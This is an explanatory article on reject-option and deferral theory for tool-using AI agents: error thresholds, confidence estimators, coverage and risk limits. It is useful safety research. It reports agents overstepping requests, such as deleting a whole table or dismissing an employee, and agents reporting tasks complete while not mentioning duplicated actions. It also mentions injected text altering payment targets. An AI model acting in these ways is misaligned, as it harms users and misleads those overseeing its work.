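# When AI agents should use a tool, abstain or defer: reject-option and deferral theory

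## The choice between acting, abstaining and deferring

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that can send commands to other software as well as write text. Each command is a tool call, such as a search, a payment, a change of settings or the deletion of a file. When the agent proposes a call, it can act, abstain or defer. If it acts, the call runs. If it abstains, the call doesn't run, and no one else decides in the agent's place. If it defers, it passes the decision to a person, another model or a verifier (a model or program that checks a proposed action before it runs). Many sources use "escalate" to mean "defer".

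The theory behind this choice dates from the 1950s, when engineers and statisticians began studying machines with a reject option, which lets a machine decline a case for a stated penalty. They based the decision to decline on the probability of an error and the losses assigned to the possible outcomes. The same calculation applies to tool calls, where a mistake can do far more harm than misreading a character.

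### Why a wrong tool call differs from a wrong answer

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the reader can notice the error and discard the answer, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls this an informational failure and contrasts it with an agent's operational failures, which persist as deleted records, submitted forms and completed payments. The paper cites a catalogue of failures by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which probes AI systems. In one, a user asks an agent to "get rid of" a record and the agent deletes the entire database table. In another, a manager wants advice on an underperforming employee and the agent dismisses the employee.

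Such changes are side effects, and they make even a retry risky. Repeating a search does no harm, but resending an email leaves the recipient with two copies. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) reports tests in which tools failed without letting the agent know whether its action had gone through. In 1,279 test episodes, at least one action took effect twice. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of those episodes, and in 80% it did so without listing any operation as uncertain. Agents showed no sign of taking more care with emails and comments, which nobody can take back, than with other actions.

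Telling the user about an ambiguity after acting does not help much. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents handled requests that matched more than one record. Under one test condition, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in its final message in 63% of the runs where it went ahead with an irreversible cancellation, but by then the cancellation had gone through.

Whether anyone can repair a mistake does not depend on whether the agent had permission to act. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three strict conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If an agent deletes a customer database, a backup meets only the first condition. The deletion is not exactly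 reversible if restoring the data takes an administrator or if customers have already heard that their accounts are gone. Restoring an old copy can also wipe out work a colleague has done since.

Waghmare and Sufi gave draft labels to 536 tools on servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They put 333 at the lowest of five levels, where read-only tools belong, and 115 at the highest, for tools with irreversible effects. When one of them reviewed 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 kept the same level and 67 moved higher. It is still plausible that most tools mainly read data and that a minority account for most of the hard decisions.

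### When acting is worth the risk

Write u for the benefit of a correct call, p for the probability that the call is wrong, and L for the loss if it is wrong. Both u and L have to be in the same unit, whether money, hours of work or some rougher scale, and both count from the state of affairs before the decision. The expected utility of an action is the average value over its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For a tool call that is

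(1 − p)u − pL.

Abstaining changes nothing, so for now it is worth 0. Acting is better when (1 − p)u − pL > 0. Collecting the terms in p gives u > p(u + L), and therefore

p < u/(u + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the error probability above which the agent should not act alone.

Suppose a company asks its agent to clear old customer records, and the agent has a tool that deletes records permanently. "Old" could mean accounts opened long ago or accounts unused for years, and the agent may have picked the wrong meaning. Say a correct deletion is worth u = 10, a wrong one does L = 400 in harm, and the chance of a wrong one is p = 0.05. The expected value of acting is then 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 400 = −10.5. Acting is worthwhile only if p is below u/(u + L) = 10/410, or about 2.4%, so the agent should leave the records alone even though the deletion is 95% likely to be right.

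The expected gains and losses from such deletions are equal when the chance of error is one in 41, or about 2.4%. Out of 41 deletions, on average 40 go right and gain 400 in total, and one goes wrong and loses 400.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to u, which is 40 to 1 here. If the loss were 190 instead of 400, a 5% risk would break even. The rule "act if the call is more likely right than wrong" is sound only when L equals u, which puts the threshold at 50%.

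Doing nothing can have a price of its own. If privacy law obliges the company to delete the records by the end of the month, keeping them costs some amount a, and abstaining is worth −a instead of 0. The agent should then act when

p < (u + a)/(u + L).

With a = 5, the threshold for the deletion rises from 2.4% to 3.7%. It reaches 5% when a = 10.5, the company's expected loss from deleting. Once a is as large as L, the threshold reaches 100% and the agent should act however doubtful the call is, because a mistake is no worse than a delay.

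### Chow's rule and Elkan's threshold

C. K. Chow derived this rule for machines that read printed characters, first in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) and then in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Print deteriorates and circuits are noisy, so a signal may fit more than one character. In the 1957 paper, Chow assigned a loss to every outcome, low for a correct reading, higher for a rejection and highest for a misreading. The best machine computes the expected loss of each possible reading and of rejecting, then chooses the option with the smallest. Different misreadings can have different losses. Chow remarked that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine.

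The 1970 paper treats the case with a single weight for all errors (We), one for all rejections (Wr) and one for all correct readings (Wc). There the machine should reject when the probability of error exceeds

t = (Wr − Wc)/(We − Wc).

For a tool call, We = L, Wc = −u and Wr = a, so t = (u + a)/(u + L), the threshold derived earlier.

The general form of Chow's rule allows different errors to have different losses. The best policy is to reject whenever the expected loss from going ahead is at least the loss from rejecting (Soen, 2025, *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*). Each case adds one of these two losses to the total, so choosing the smaller one every time minimizes the total. For a tool call, if losses are measured relative to the best outcome, a correct call, then a wrong call has a loss of u + L and abstaining has a loss of u + a. The agent should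 therefore abstain when p(u + L) ≥ u + a.

This form also covers calls that can go wrong in several ways. Suppose the deletion has a 4% chance of removing a few live accounts, at a loss of 100, and a 1% chance of emptying the whole table, at a loss of 1,600. The expected loss from errors is 4 + 16 = 20, the same as from a 5% chance of losing 400. L is therefore the average loss across the possible errors, weighted by their probabilities, and a rare but severe error can account for most of it.

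Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) reaches the threshold through classification, the task of sorting cases into categories. It assigns a cost to each pairing of a prediction with the truth and chooses the prediction with the lowest expected cost. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, write the resulting threshold as FP/(FP + FN), where FP is the cost of a false positive and FN the cost of a false negative. For an agent, a false positive is running a wrong call, which costs L, and a false negative is withholding a correct one, which forgoes u. The agent should therefore act only if its chance of being right is at least L/(u + L). For the deletion this is 97.6%, which is equivalent to Chow's maximum 2.4% chance of being wrong.

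Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit-card transaction. Approving a legitimate transaction earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. Refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, while refusing a thief gains $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On these figures, the bank should approve a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is below about 15%, a $1,000 purchase below 3.8%, and a $10,000 purchase below 2.1%. The bank should therefore refuse some large purchases even though they are probably legitimate. An agent that makes payments faces much the same choice, and a single risk limit for all payments would be too strict for small sums or too lax for large ones.

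Elkan also advised measuring every benefit from one fixed baseline, the state before the decision, because it is easy to count a missed gain twice. In the deletion example, the value of acting already includes the benefit of 10. Also subtracting 10 from the value of abstaining, for the missed benefit, raises the error threshold to 20/410, or 4.9%. The agent would then go ahead with a deletion that has a 4% chance of error, although the expected utility of that deletion is −6.4.

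### Calibration and coverage

Everything so far takes p as known. In practice p is an estimate, and at a minimum it should be calibrated, so that among calls given a 10% chance of error, about 10% turn out wrong. But calibration alone is not enough. Suppose an agent receives 100 deletion requests, with five expected errors. If it assigns a 5% chance of error to every request, it is calibrated, but it can only run all of them, for an expected total of −1,050, or run none. Suppose a better estimator splits the same requests into 80 with a 1% chance of error and 20 with a 21% chance. The agent can then run the 80, each with an expected value of 5.9, and abstain on the rest, for an expected total of 472.

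Coverage is the share of cases in which the agent acts rather than abstaining or deferring, here 80%. Selective risk is the average loss over those cases. Counting only losses from errors, selective risk falls from 20 to 4 per deletion when the agent runs only the safer 80% of deletions instead of all of them.

Chow proved that if the probabilities are exact and the threshold t is the same for every case, the error rate among accepted cases cannot exceed t. He also proved that lowering t slightly avoids one error for about every 1/t additional rejections. That is about 41 rejections per error at a threshold of 2.4% and 100 at 1%, so as the threshold falls, the agent gives up more useful work for each error it avoids.

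### What the rule leaves open

The most practical difficulty is obtaining p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case. An exact value of p is unnecessary, since the decision depends only on which side of the threshold p lies. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) bases its method on this point. But even that is hard to determine when the threshold is 2.4%, because telling an error rate of 2% from one of 3% takes well over a thousand past deletions with known outcomes, and a newly installed tool has none.

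The choice is harder in unfamiliar cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. A case is ambiguous when the available information does not settle the answer or the model cannot capture the pattern, and novel when it is too unlike anything in the training data. The two meanings of "old" are an example of ambiguity, while a database organised unlike any the agent has seen is an example of novelty. A confidence score learned on other databases may be unreliable on the new one.

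Someone also has to set L. According to the abstract that accompanies Elkan (2001) in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, costs in many domains differ from case to case, as probabilities do, and both are unknown in advance, so a system has to estimate both. Tool makers can supply a hint, since the Model Context Protocol lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but the specification treats these marks as advisory (*Small agents should know what their tools do*, 2026).

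Benchmarks also set L, usually unintentionally. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an observation by Kapoor and colleagues that current graders of web agents give a score of zero both for abstaining and for leaking the user's credit card details. Under that scoring, L is 0, so the threshold is u/u = 100%, and an agent tuned to the benchmark should always act.

Chow's rule does not fully cover deferral. Chow's rejected characters went to "rescan or manual inspection", and the single number Wr represented everything that happened to them afterwards. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of rejecting vary from case to case, which helps if some deletion lists take an hour to check and others a minute. But it does not account for a reviewer who sometimes approves a wrong deletion, which makes the value of deferring depend on the reviewer's errors as well as the agent's.

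The rule also compares a single tool call with inaction, while most agents have several tools. An agent asked to clear old records may be able to archive them instead of deleting them, which is less useful but much less risky. A score that multiplies usefulness by safety does not always rank these two options in the same order as their expected utilities.

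## Deciding whether to run one proposed tool call

When an agent has already written a tool call and can only run it or drop it, the threshold u/(u + L) settles the choice once p is estimated. An obvious source for that estimate is the model's raw confidence in the whole call, which is the product of the probabilities it assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word). *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) tested this measure on three small models. When mistakes were heavily penalized, an agent that relied on it did worse than one that never called a tool. The paper's alternative, MICE (model-internal confidence estimators), uses the model's internal states to estimate whether a call is correct.

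### How MICE estimates the chance of error

A language model produces text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B. Each layer revises a list of numbers, the hidden state, at every position in the text. Normally the model converts only the last layer's version into a token. MICE also converts the earlier versions, using a technique called the logit lens. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes the tool call as usual, picking the most probable token each time.
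2. At each earlier layer, MICE multiplies the hidden states by the matrix that the model uses to score its vocabulary at the end, and takes the top token at every position. In Llama 3 8B this gives 31 preliminary versions of the call, each as long as the final one.
3. A separate language model compares each preliminary version with the final call and computes their BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are.
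4. A classifier takes the 31 similarity scores and the raw confidence, and outputs the probability that the call is correct.

The researchers trained the classifier on calls they had already marked as right or wrong. They built one version with logistic regression and another with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They left formatting such as "action:" out of the raw confidence calculation because it appears in every call and only adds noise.

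The hypothesis was that a tool call is more trustworthy if it forms gradually over the later layers than if it changes abruptly near the end. For a question about rain in Sydney, layers 5 and 15 gave gibberish, layer 25 gave fragments including "weather" and "Sydney", and layer 31 gave most of the finished call.

### From a probability to a decision

MICE attaches a utility to each of four outcomes: running a correct call (tp), running a wrong one (fp), dropping a wrong one (tn) and dropping a correct one (fn). The agent runs the call when its estimated chance of being correct exceeds

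τ = (tn − fp) / [(tp − fn) + (tn − fp)].

The difference tn − fp is the gain from dropping a wrong call instead of running it, and tp − fn is the gain from running a correct call instead of dropping it. Here, tp = u and fp = −L. If dropping a call is worth 0 whether or not it was correct, then τ = L/(u + L), which is the basic rule written as a minimum probability that the call is correct. As before, a penalty a for not acting lowers the threshold, in this case to (L − a)/(u + L).

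The values tn and fn are usually close because nothing runs in either case, but they can differ because of what happens next. Subramani and colleagues note that asking the user a good clarifying question may be slightly easier when the dropped call was correct. Dropping a correct call then does a little less harm, so the confidence required to run a call rises.

They set u = 1 and tn = fn = 0, and tested three values of L:

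| Setting | Loss from a wrong call (L) | Required chance of being correct | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Medium risk | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High risk | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Their measure, expected tool-calling utility, is the average utility per request when the agent follows the threshold. Even the high-risk setting has a much smaller ratio of L to u than the earlier case of deleting customer records, where L was 40 times u.

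The measure also applies the same penalty L to every wrong call within a setting. Yet the paper's examples of wrong calls are a tennis query that looks up Venus Williams instead of Serena, and a request to remove one file that becomes a command to wipe the filesystem. The researchers acknowledge that a more careful version would set a separate utility for each pair of correct and chosen actions.

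### How much MICE gains over never acting

The test requests came from a synthetic dataset covering 50 APIs, the interfaces through which programs use outside services. GPT-3.5-turbo generated plausible requests and used feedback from running the calls to find presumably correct answers. The researchers used 1,500 requests for training, 750 for tuning and 750 for testing, and counted a call as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer.

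The paper compares MICE with raw confidence and with two standard ways of recalibrating it. The histogram method sorts the training calls into 25 bins by raw confidence, then replaces each new call's raw confidence with the share of correct calls in its bin. Kernel regression does much the same with a smooth curve instead of bins. The results below are in units of u per request, and the MICE rows use its best version, the random forest.

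| Setting and confidence estimate | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium risk, raw confidence | 0.015 | −0.129 | −0.209 |
| Medium risk, histogram | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| Medium risk, MICE | 0.100 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| High risk, raw confidence | −0.323 | −0.579 | −1.528 |
| High risk, histogram | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| High risk, MICE | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.013 |

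Always abstaining scores 0 in every row, so at high risk MICE does only slightly better than never making a call. A score of 0.024 over 750 requests totals 18u, the same as 27 correct calls and one wrong one. For Llama 3.2 the total is about 10u, and the improvement over the recalibrated baselines was not statistically significant.

The low-risk scores imply that Llama 3 8B wrote a correct call for about 42% of requests and the other two models for about 31%. A perfect estimator would run only those calls and score 0.42 or 0.31 at every risk level. At high risk, MICE achieved 4% to 7% of the perfect score. Running every call at that risk level would have scored about −4.8 for Llama 3 8B, so even raw confidence avoided most of the loss, but it still scored worse than running no calls.

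The medium-risk results are stronger, with significant gains on all three models. At low risk the methods scored about the same, because running nearly every proposed call is close to the best policy when the penalty for a mistake is a ninth of the reward for a success.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the internal layers. Averaged over all thresholds, the random forest scored 0.144 on Llama 3 8B. A logistic regression scored 0.120 with raw confidence alone and just 0.125 with the layer comparisons added.

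MICE does worse on new tools. The researchers trained it on 49 APIs, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 50. At high risk, the random forest scored −0.016, −0.008 and −0.068 on the three models, so always abstaining would have been better for each. But a few labelled examples help. With 300 of them, about six per API, the random forest outperformed kernel regression trained on all 1,500.

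MICE is also slow. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal et al., 2026) estimates that it makes each query take 40 to 50 times longer when the agent's model is the same size as the model that computes BERTScore. The paper introduces a successor to MICE, called ACUTE, which trains a classifier directly on the hidden states. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the classifier added 0.00007 seconds to a generation that took almost 16 seconds. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't use them.

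### Calibration and the power to tell right calls from wrong ones

The histogram rows contain zeros because the two recalibrated baselines' estimates clustered around the average accuracy. No call had an estimate as high as 0.9, so at high risk the agent dropped every call. Poor calibration doesn't explain the zeros, since both baselines had calibration errors between 0.027 and 0.050, about the same as the MICE random forest, compared with 0.184 to 0.312 for raw confidence.

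The extreme case is a predictor that always outputs the base rate, like the one that gave every deletion request a 5% chance of error. Suppose 70% of an agent's calls are correct and the predictor outputs 0.7 for each. Over 100 calls, the agent scores 70 − 30 = 40 at medium risk. At high risk it scores 0, because 0.7 is below the threshold of 0.9 and it runs none of them. A perfect estimator would score 70 in both settings. If 95% of the calls are correct, the base rate is above the high-risk threshold, so the agent runs all 100 and scores 95 − 45 = 50 out of a possible 95.

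The base-rate predictor lacks discrimination, the ability to tell correct calls from wrong ones. AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct call gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

An estimator can also discriminate well while being badly calibrated. Subramani and colleagues describe one that outputs 0.75 for every correct call and 0.25 for every wrong one. Its calibration error is 0.25, yet an agent using it would make no mistakes with a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent would never act. A few labelled calls are enough to fix this by replacing 0.75 with 1 and 0.25 with 0. Remapping the base-rate predictor's scores can't separate correct calls from wrong ones, because it gives every call the same score.

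The theory of scoring probabilities makes the same separation. For any proper loss, meaning one that an honest probability minimises, *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) divides the expected loss into calibration error and refinement error. Part of the refinement error comes from information lost in the score, and recalibration cannot directly reduce that part (*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, 2026).

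ACUTE's tests on tool calls show that a better-calibrated estimator can still lead to worse decisions. The researchers scored each estimator from 0, for making the wrong decision on every call, to 1, for making the right one, averaged over all cost ratios. Across six models, a base-rate predictor had a calibration error of 0.001 and scored 0.78, while one version of ACUTE had a calibration error of 0.06 and scored 0.88. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, therefore calls calibration "necessary but not sufficient".

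In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) treat calibration as secondary when an agent can abstain. They compared confidence scores on eight models, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.78 on a mixture of tasks. On requests that needed several calls and came with irrelevant tools, dropping the 30% of calls with the least confidence raised accuracy from 79% to 86%.

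Their view makes sense for a developer who decides in advance what share of calls to drop, since only the ranking matters then. But a threshold calculated from u and L is a probability, so the score must be one too. At high risk, 86% accuracy is also not enough, because the remaining calls would have an average value of 0.86 − 9 × 0.14 = −0.4. The agent would have to drop many more.

A developer who tunes the threshold directly doesn't need calibrated probabilities. In *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026) have a model write the same call several times and train a classifier on how much the versions differ. They chose the threshold that maximised a score on training data: the number of correct calls minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total. This score sets L equal to u, so a developer with a different ratio of L to u would have to retune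 the threshold. On one benchmark, the filter raised a Llama 3.2 3B agent's score from 0.34 to 0.54.

The filter also misses errors that the model makes consistently. In one case the agent had to average a list of decimal numbers, but all five times it wrote a call for a list of whole numbers. Because the versions did not vary, the filter could not detect the error.

### A clinical agent that can stop at three points

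*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies Chow's rule to an agent that takes several steps before it answers or declines a question about intensive-care patients. The agent writes SQL queries to a database, looks at the results and revises its queries. It can go wrong by giving an incorrect answer or by answering a question that the database has no information on.

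Their system, Sentinel, leaves the agent unchanged and adds two classifiers that take the transcript so far as input. One estimates whether the question is answerable, and the other whether the answer will be correct. Sentinel can intervene in three ways:

- It refuses the question if it looks unanswerable, often before the first query. The researchers set this threshold so that it wrongly refused at most 0.5% of answerable questions in the calibration data.
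- It halts a run when the estimated chance of success falls below a level that they tuned on the same data.
- It withholds a finished answer if the chance that it is correct is below L/(u + L).

With u = 1, the researchers tested L at 1, 4 and 9, which puts the last threshold at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. They also gave one point for refusing an unanswerable question, so withholding has an expected score slightly above 0. If the chance that the question is unanswerable is ε, the exact threshold is (L + ε)/(1 + L). Using this threshold changed no score by more than 0.01.

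Because the threshold is a probability, Sentinel recalibrates the second classifier with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed frequencies. This reduced the calibration error on new questions from 0.25 to between 0.03 and 0.07.

The final test used about 2,100 questions, 3% of them unanswerable, so a system that refused everything would score +0.03. With L = 1, Sentinel raised GPT-4o's score from +0.08 to +0.24. Coverage fell from 84% to 55%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 54% to 69%. Four of the five agents tested scored significantly higher than a system that refused everything would.

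With L = 9, GPT-4o alone scored −3.02. Sentinel raised the score to +0.03, the same as refusing everything. The estimated chance of being correct exceeded 0.9 on only three questions. None of the five agents did significantly better than refusing everything at L = 4 or L = 9. As with MICE at high risk, nearly all the benefit came from stopping an unreliable agent from acting.

At L = 1, halting runs early saved 13% of GPT-4o's steps without lowering its score, and up to 28% of the other agents' steps while lowering their scores by at most 0.01. The saving for GPT-4o rose to 42% at higher stakes, but by then the system was delivering almost nothing, and refusing every question at the start would have saved all the steps.

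These results depend heavily on how answers are graded. The main figures use GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which can accept an answer that takes a different form from the reference. In an audit of cases where an answer did not exactly match the reference, the judge agreed with human raters 74% of the time. Under exact matching, GPT-4o's gain over refusing everything at L = 1 shrinks from 0.21 to 0.03, and at L = 4 it becomes a loss of 0.11.

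How well the signal separated correct runs from incorrect ones depended on how each agent failed. The AUROC for correctness was 0.92 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Phi-4-mini, whose failed runs had many database errors and quick fabrications. It was only 0.76 for GPT-4o, whose failed runs looked more like its successful ones. Song and colleagues warn that the signal may weaken as agents improve.

Much of the signal for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B came from running queries, with AUROC rising from 0.74 on the question alone to 0.90 after one step. Sentinel can use this evidence because the queries only read data, and the risky act, delivering the answer, comes last. With a deletion, the result comes too late to inform the decision, but the agent can still run a read-only query first, for instance to count how many of the records belong to active customers.

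## Limits on error rates and aversion to rare severe harm

The threshold u/(u + L) requires an estimate of L, and sometimes nobody can give a convincing one. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a car's autopilot, which must decide when to hand control back to the driver. A developer can avoid estimating L by setting a maximum error rate and letting the system act as often as it can within that limit.

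Chow's rule also considers only the average loss, so it treats a 1% chance of losing 1,600 the same as a 4% chance of losing 400. Some users would much rather face the second. They can keep the loss assigned to each outcome but give rare severe outcomes more weight than an average does.

### Acting as often as an error limit allows

A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, so a developer can see how often a system can act at each error rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits the curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), who assumed for their own learning method that some rule makes no errors on the cases it accepts.

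Geifman and El-Yaniv did not make that assumption. They searched for the lowest confidence cut-off at which a trained image classifier would keep its error rate on accepted images within a chosen limit. They allowed a 0.1% chance that the error rate would exceed the limit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the classifier was wrong on 6.5% of images when it classified all of them. With a limit of 1%, it classified 79% of new images and got 0.9% of those wrong.

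Setting a limit still implicitly assigns a loss to rejecting. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best rule has the same form whether the developer sets this loss directly, limits selective risk or requires a minimum coverage. As in Chow's rule, the system acts only if the expected loss is below a threshold, though it may have to choose at random in cases exactly at the threshold.

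When the developer sets a limit, the threshold is that limit plus a nonnegative amount b, which depends on the mix of cases. The threshold can exceed the limit because the limit applies to the average, so very safe calls can offset some that are riskier than the limit.

If every error costs the same, a threshold γ on the chance of error matches Chow's rule with γ = u/(u + L). The limit therefore implies a price:

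L/u = (1 − γ)/γ.

Of the earlier 100 deletion requests, 80 have a 1% chance of error and 20 have a 21% chance, with u = 10 and L = 400. The average chance of error is 5%, so under a 5% limit the agent runs them all. Running the 20 riskier requests makes sense only if L is at most about 3.8 (79/21) times u, but here it is 40 times u.

Even a 2% limit, which is stricter than the break-even chance of 2.4%, allows about four of the risky deletions, at an expected loss of 76 each. If the 80 safe deletions had a 2% chance of error instead of 1%, the same limit would allow none of the risky ones. The loss that a limit implicitly assigns to an error therefore changes with the workload, even though the company's actual losses stay the same.

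A strict limit can also force a system to decline much of its work. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that a system with an average error of μ over all cases must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them to meet a limit of α. For a model that extracts names from text with an average error of 24%, a 10% limit means declining at least 15.6% of inputs. The model can decline that few only if it would have got every declined input completely wrong. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) notes that a system that always abstains satisfies any such limit, so a claim that an agent met its limit is of little use without its coverage, the share of cases it did not decline.

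### How much data a limit needs

To test a threshold against a limit, a developer takes n past calls that the threshold would have accepted and whose outcomes are known, and measures their average loss on a scale from 0 to 1. This measured risk could be lower than the true selective risk by chance.

Hoeffding's inequality puts a bound on that luck. If the n losses are independent, the chance that the measured risk falls short of the true risk by m or more is at most e^(−2nm²). The rule for choosing a threshold follows in three steps:

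1. The developer chooses a limit ε and a probability δ, the acceptable chance of approving any threshold that breaks the limit.
2. With K candidate thresholds to test, each gets an equal share of that chance, δ/K.
3. Setting e^(−2nm²) equal to δ/K and solving for m gives the safety margin √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)).

The developer may therefore accept a threshold if

measured risk + √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)) ≤ ε,

and would normally pick the accepted threshold with the highest coverage. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, state this rule for tool calls. It is a case of a general method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, which treats every threshold as a hypothesis to test.

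With K = 20 and δ = 0.1, ln(K/δ) is about 5.3, and the margins are as follows:

| Accepted calls with known outcomes (n) | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 16.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 |

A developer with 1,000 accepted calls cannot certify a 5% limit on the error rate, even if every call was correct. Certifying a 2% limit takes at least 6,623 accepted calls with no errors. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a margin of about one percentage point ruled out limits below 1.4%.

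Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound because it covers any loss between 0 and 1. If each call is simply right or wrong, the developer can instead use the exact binomial calculation that Geifman and El-Yaniv used. This calculation finds the highest error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors. With the same K and δ, 263 accepted calls without an error are enough to meet a 2% limit. For 1,000 calls with 10 errors, the exact upper bound on the true error rate is about 2.1%, compared with 6.1% from Hoeffding's inequality.

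Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a developer who tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure does not have to divide δ by K. At n = 1,000, this cuts the Hoeffding margin from 5.1 points to 3.4.

Better bounds help only to a limited extent. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit, Kotte could certify 51 with Hoeffding's inequality, 72 with a bound that uses the variance of the losses, and 80 with a method based on sequential betting. Many of the rest failed because the models made too many errors.

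The guarantee also requires that the past calls be independent and come from the same source as future ones, and that the developer fix the candidate thresholds before looking at the data. Calls within one task depend on each other, so Zhang and colleagues take only one from each task. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, the error exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. An agent with a newly installed tool is in much the same position, because its thresholds were set on calls to other tools.

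### KnowNo, a robot that asks for help

An early system to put a limit of this kind on a language-model planner was KnowNo, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built it for ambiguous instructions, such as a request to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. It works as follows:

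1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, A to D, and the system adds option E for a step not on the list.
2. The model chooses a letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off. These options form the prediction set.
4. If the set holds one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks the right option from the set, or halts the robot if the right one is missing.

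The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses examples with known answers to build sets that contain the right answer at a chosen frequency. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 scenarios, which took an hour and a half for one-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones. For a target of 85%, the standard method sets the cut-off so that the right option reaches it in 341 of the 400 scenarios. If a new scenario from the same source is added and all 401 are ranked by the score of their right option, the new one is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its right option reaches the cut-off at least 85% of the time. Ren and colleagues lowered the cut-off slightly so that the target would hold with 99% probability for the particular 400 examples they had drawn.

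For tasks with several steps, each sequence was scored by the model's lowest confidence in a correct option at any step, so that the target applied to the whole task.

In a kitchen test with an 85% target, the robot and its human helper chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and completed the task in 76%. The robot asked for help in 67% of trials. A baseline that used the same probabilities without calibration needed help in 81% of trials to match the rate of correct plans. A robot that never asked for help chose a correct plan in 62% of trials and completed the task in 51%. In a harder test with a 75% target, where the robot sorted three food items, it asked for help at some point in 92% of trials.

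KnowNo's guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model's probabilities are, but a worse model produces larger prediction sets and so more requests for help. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, 87% of plans were still right, while the share of cases that needed help rose to 86%.

The guarantee covers only the plan. It assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out the step and that the person answers correctly. It does not cover the 11-point gap between correct plans and completed tasks in the kitchen.

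It also covers the robot and the person together, and limits the robot's errors when acting alone much less. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone in 33% of trials. An overall failure rate of 15% would meet the target even if every failure occurred in those trials, which would make the robot wrong 45% of the time when it acted alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) draws this distinction and controls the error rate among accepted outputs instead. That rate matters more for an agent that runs tool calls unsupervised.

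In later work, *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner to produce smaller prediction sets, so it asks for help less often. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes other extensions, including one that distinguishes ambiguous instructions from difficult ones and one for web agents that combines the uncertainty of individual steps with that of the whole task.

### Errors of different sizes

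The main objection to a limit on the rate of errors is that it ignores how much harm each error does. KnowNo, for example, counts a metal bowl in the microwave and a misplaced toy block as one failure each. An agent can therefore meet the limit even if its few errors are the most harmful ones.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) shows how this can happen inside tool calls. The paper covers attacks in which text from an email or webpage changes part of a call against the user's wishes. Such text may reasonably influence the body of an email, but not the account that receives a payment. In the paper's data, fields that name a target, such as a recipient or account, make up about 12% of all fields. A 1% limit on errors across all fields therefore allows up to about 8% of target fields to be wrong (1%/0.12). In one test with a 10% overall limit, only 2.9% of all fields were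 wrong, but the system let through every attacked target field.

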